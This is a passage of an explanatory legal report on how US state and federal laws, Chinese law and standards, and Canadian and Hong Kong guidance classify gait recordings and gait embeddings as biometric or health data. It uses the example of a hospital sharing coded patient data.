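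### California and Washington name gait

California's Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit businesses that are above a certain size or have data on many people. Its definition of biometric information, reproduced in the 2024 amending law *SB 1223*, includes "gait patterns or rhythms" and "sleep, health, or exercise data that contain identifying information". *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have amended the section that contains this definition, but a committee held the bill back in August 2026.

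Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines biometric data to include "gait patterns or rhythms that contain identifying information" (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 19.373.010*). The Act does not define gait, and Nevada's health data law also mentions gait, according to BCLP's *Washington My Health Data Act FAQs processing biometric data*.

Washington's condition about identifying information could mean that the data must come with a name or account number, or that the walk itself must be distinctive enough to identify someone. The second reading makes more sense, because adding a name would make almost any data identifying. It also fits the state's general definition, which covers data that identify a consumer "individually or in combination with other data".

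Neither law sets a threshold for how distinctive a walk must be to be covered. A company could argue that wrist data do not identify anyone, since software ranked the right person first in only about 5% of the separate-day NHANES tests. A customer could reply that Washington's definition includes data that identify a person when combined with other data, such as age and sex.

Under California's law, biometric information must be "used or intended to be used" to establish identity. Until 2023, it was enough that the information could be used this way. Under Washington's law, the test is still whether the data identify someone, regardless of the company's purpose. The table shows how this difference affects three uses of gait embeddings.

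| Use of gait embeddings | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| A gym checks its members at the door | Biometric | Biometric |
| A running app coaches users and never identifies them by gait | Probably not biometric | Biometric if the walk could identify the runner |
| An employer records who came to work | Biometric | Outside the Act, which excludes people acting as employees |

In Washington, biometric data also count as consumer health data, even if nobody uses them to learn about health. The gym's embeddings are therefore clearly health data there, although their status as health data under the GDPR is uncertain. The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as an insurer's estimate of diabetes risk from a customer's walk.

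A Washington company generally needs consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires. The Act also prohibits selling the data without the consumer's signed authorisation, according to Medcurity's *Chapter 19.373 RCW Washington My Health My Data Act*. Consumers can sue, and the attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation, according to Centraleyes' *Washington Privacy Law*. Californians have weaker rights. They can ask a business to delete their data or limit its use of sensitive data, but the business usually doesn't need their consent first, and they can sue only over certain data breaches.

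The Washington law would have little effect on an ordinary hospital. Perkins Coie's *My Health, My Data Act Part 1* explains that legislators aimed it at organisations outside the federal health privacy law. The Washington law also excludes public-interest research if an independent ethics board oversees the work and has found its safeguards reasonable, including those against re-identification.

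### What American hospitals must remove

The privacy rule under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use and share patient records. The restrictions end once the records are de-identified, which a hospital can do in two ways.

Under the first method, known as safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. The list doesn't mention gait, but gait could fall under "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", because the rule doesn't define that term and gives the prints only as examples. The list also contains full-face photographs and comparable images, and ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data.

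An average walking speed of 1.2 metres per second can stay in the data because many patients share it. Whether a gait embedding can stay is much less clear. An embedding that can pick a patient out of a group works much like the voice prints on the list, so a hospital that leaves it in takes a legal risk. The hospital could argue that it computed the embedding to study disease and that nobody has shown it to be unique.

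The second way is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could use the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient. The expert must document the analysis. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

Government guidance from 2012 suggests that experts consider three properties of each piece of data, and all three suit gait well:

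- *Replicability* is whether the information stays the same over time. A birth date does, while a blood sugar reading does not. Gait lies somewhere in between.
- *Availability* is whether other sources contain the same information with a name attached. Few people have named recordings of walking, but smartwatch companies may have a great many.
- *Distinguishability* is how far the information separates one person from others. For gait, this depends on the sensor, the software and the number of patients.

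Suppose a hospital wants to share wrist recordings of 2,000 patients with a smartwatch company that already has named recordings of 400 of them. If the company's software ranks the right patient first 5% of the time, it could correctly name 20 patients. If it does so half the time, it could name 200. A university group with no named recordings could name none. An expert could therefore approve sharing with the university and refuse the company, even though the data are identical.

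The guidance also notes that some experts limit their approval to a fixed period. This makes sense for gait because recognition software keeps improving, and an expiry date stops the hospital from relying on an old estimate for new recipients.

Researchers can also receive a "limited data set" under an agreement that forbids them to identify or contact patients. The hospital must still remove biometric identifiers, but not data that falls only under the catch-all category of other unique characteristics. Whether the data set may include gait embeddings therefore depends largely on whether they count as biometric identifiers. If they do, the hospital needs another basis for sharing them, such as the patients' written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board.

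HIPAA generally does not stop an outside recipient of de-identified patient data from trying to name the patients. California has partly closed this gap. Since 2020, state law has prohibited re-identifying data de-identified under HIPAA, with a few exceptions such as testing the de-identification. Contracts to sell or license such data must include the ban if one party lives or does business in California. An employer that matched a patient's gait to her de-identified hospital record could break this law without collecting biometric data itself.

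### The Federal Trade Commission

Companies outside HIPAA must still follow the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In May 2023 the FTC issued a policy statement on how the ban applies to biometric information. The statement lists gait as an example of such information and also covers data derived from a recording if someone could reasonably use the data to identify the person recorded. This definition does not depend on the company's purpose, so the running app's embeddings could count even though the app never uses them to identify anyone.

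The statement explains how the FTC interprets existing law and does not create new legal duties. To show that a practice is unfair, the agency must still prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC listed practices it would examine, such as secretly collecting biometric information or failing to assess foreseeable harm beforehand. A gym that told its members it stored no biometric data while keeping their gait embeddings would risk a charge of deception.

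In December 2023, the FTC alleged that facial recognition used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters and that the company had not tested its accuracy. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The same issues would arise if a shop used gait to search for known thieves.

The ban generally does not reach non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals.

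### Sending gait data to foreign buyers

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is a national security rule that took effect on 8 April 2025. It restricts commercial deals that could give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of data about Americans. The department fears that these governments could use the data to track or blackmail soldiers and officials, or to intimidate dissidents. The rule prohibits some deals, such as selling the data, and allows others, such as hiring a contractor who can see the data, only if they meet security requirements.

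The Code of Federal Regulations' *Biometric identifiers* (2025) defines the term as physical characteristics and behaviours used to recognise people, including gait, "that are enrolled in a biometric system and the templates created by the system". *What is "Bulk U.S. Sensitive Personal Data"?* (2025) notes that the rule defines neither "biometric system" nor "templates". A gym's list of members' gait embeddings clearly qualifies. A hospital's embeddings probably do not qualify if nobody uses them to recognise patients, although they are still health data.

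Whether gait embeddings count as biometric identifiers or only as health data affects how many patients' records a hospital can transfer before the Justice Department's rule applies. The threshold is more than 1,000 Americans for biometric identifiers (Code of Federal Regulations, *Bulk*, 2025) and more than 10,000 for health data (Biometric Update, *Sensitive data protections expand under sweeping new DOJ rules*). An American hospital would therefore be prohibited from selling the embeddings and diagnoses of 2,000 patients to a Chinese company if the embeddings counted as biometric identifiers, but probably not if they were only health data.

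Splitting the sale would not avoid the rule, which adds up all deals between the same parties over 12 months. Three sales, each covering the biometric identifiers of 400 different people, would total 1,200 people, above the threshold. Removing names would not avoid it either, because the rule covers bulk data even when they are encrypted, pseudonymised or anonymised. The rule therefore does not depend on the difficult question of whether gait data can be anonymous. However, it exempts work under federal grants and contracts, which could include some hospital research. It also gives patients little protection if the buyer is an American insurer.

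### China's standard for gait data

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, sets stricter rules for sensitive personal information, including separate consent and an impact assessment. The law lists biometric data as an example of such information but does not mention gait. In September 2024 a national standards committee published guidelines that list gait alongside faces, voiceprints and fingerprints, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Guidelines on Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* (2024).

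The guidelines are not binding. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 adopts essentially the same examples, according to DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025). Under both documents, data are sensitive if a leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. A company could therefore argue that a particular gait recording is not sensitive because it is harmless. But ordinary data can become sensitive when combined.

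China also has a standard specifically for gait, GB/T 41773-2022, in force since 1 May 2023. Code of China's English version, *Information security technology—Security requirements of gait recognition data* (2022), defines gait recognition data as data "obtained from gait sample and its processing". Data can meet this definition without being used to identify anyone, and the standard expressly mentions the analysis of posture and behaviour. However, a gait sample is a video or a sequence of images, so acceleration readings from a watch seem to fall outside the standard. They would still be personal information under the PIPL if they relate to an identifiable person.

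*Research on Standardization of Security of Gait Recognition Data* (Li, Liu et al., 2023) summarises the requirements for three kinds of use. In all three, organisations must clearly tell people about the collection and its risks, encrypt the data, control access to it and obtain separate consent for special uses. They must also delete the data promptly and irrecoverably when, for example, someone withdraws consent or closes an account. The table shows the requirements that differ between the three uses.

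| Use | Examples | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Remote monitoring, doors that open by gait | Store different categories of data separately |
| No identification | Early diagnosis, rehabilitation, dance training | Do not link the data to identity |
| Scientific experiments | Research on gait algorithms, competitions | Obtain written consent, no commercial use |

This scheme is hard to apply to the hospital. Diagnosis belongs to the second group, but a doctor who analyses Anna's walk must know that it is Anna's. The rule makes more sense if it applies to the team that analyses the recordings, while another part of the hospital keeps the names. Research on disease could belong to the second or third group, so a cautious hospital would follow the rules for both. Li and colleagues list as one of the main risks that someone will use data collected for another purpose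 to identify people, as an employer would by searching hospital data for Anna.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so breaking one is not in itself an offence. The PIPL is binding, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. Recommended standards can still matter when regulators decide whether a company has obeyed the law. Morgan Lewis expects the 2025 standard to serve as a benchmark, but notes that local regulators may interpret it differently (*China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1*, 2025).

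The gait standard's origins are a reason for some caution. Watrix, a company that sells gait recognition, led the drafting, and Li and several co-authors work for Watrix or the police. The drafting bodies listed in *Information security technology* (2022) also include Huawei, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and institutes of the Ministry of Public Security. They understand the technology well, but most have an interest in its use. Watrix also helped the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau draft *公共视频图像步态检索技术要求*, a technical standard for searching public video by gait, which refers to the data security standard.

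The PIPL matters more than the standard for such cameras. Article 26 allows equipment that records or identifies people in public places only where public security requires it and clear signs are posted. Police searches fit this purpose. Other uses of the data need each person's separate consent, so a shopping centre could not easily use security footage to recognise returning customers by gait.

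According to Morgan Lewis, China's 2025 standard lets organisations protect de-identified sensitive information as ordinary personal information, so a hospital that replaced patients' names with codes would reduce its duties. This rule suits a list of bank accounts better than gait data, because a gait embedding can still identify someone after the name is removed. Data falls outside the PIPL only if it is anonymised, which the law defines as processing it so that identification is impossible and the process cannot be reversed. Read literally, that test is very hard to meet for a detailed recording of a walk.

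### Canada and Hong Kong

In August 2025, Canada's federal privacy commissioner published guidance on biometric data, with separate versions for businesses and federal institutions. It covers behavioural characteristics such as gait as well as physical ones. The guidance treats biometric information as sensitive when it can uniquely identify someone, so the accuracy of gait recognition matters in Canada too. It explains how the commissioner applies Canada's privacy laws but is not itself a law.

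The guidance concentrates on whether an organisation should use biometrics at all. A business needs a legitimate purpose, and the system must be effective, no more intrusive than necessary and proportionate to its benefits. A gym that wanted to replace membership cards with gait recognition would have to explain why cards were not good enough. It would normally need express consent and should offer members another way to enter. A system that often failed when people changed their shoes might not count as effective.

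Most Canadian hospitals follow provincial health privacy laws. Ontario's law covers health information if it is reasonably foreseeable that someone could use it, alone or with other information, to identify the patient. It also generally prohibits people from trying to identify patients in de-identified data, much as California law does.

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, takes a broad view of when biometric data are personal. Its 2020 guide to collecting and using biometric data, *收集及使用生物辨識資料指引*, covers behavioural data such as handwriting and typing rhythm. The guide treats fingerprints and numerical templates as personal data because linking them to another database can reveal who someone is, even though an ordinary person may be unable to identify anyone from them. The same reasoning would apply to a gait embedding stored under a code.

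### The hospital case under each law

The table shows how these rules apply to the hospital that computes gait embeddings to study disease and shares them along with diagnoses, replacing patients' names with codes. The last column covers a company that receives the data and uses Anna's gait to search for her in it.

| Law or guidance | Does it name gait? | The hospital shares the coded data | The company searches for Anna |
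|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | No | Not covered | Not covered, unless the software also scans faces or hands |
| Texas, biometric identifier law | No | Not covered | Not covered, unless the software also scans faces or hands |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act and related rules | Yes | Mostly exempt as patient data | Generally prohibited if the hospital de-identified the data under HIPAA |
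| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Yes | Mostly exempt if HIPAA or research rules apply | Biometric and health data if the Act applies, so consent is normally needed |
| US federal law, HIPAA | No, but "biometric identifiers" may include it | Needs authorisation, an expert's approval or another permitted route | Often not covered once the data are de-identified, though a contract may forbid it |
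| US federal policy, FTC statement | Yes | Little effect on a non-profit hospital | Could be an unfair or deceptive practice |
| US federal law, Justice Department rule | Yes, if enrolled in a biometric system | Restricts deals with the listed countries, above 10,000 patients for health data | The threshold falls to 1,000 people for biometric identifiers |
| China, PIPL and the gait standard | Only in the standard | Health data need separate consent, and the standard adds written consent for experiments | A new purpose that needs separate consent |
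| Canada, federal guidance | Yes | Provincial health law usually applies instead | Sensitive if gait can uniquely identify Anna, so express consent and a proportionate purpose are needed |
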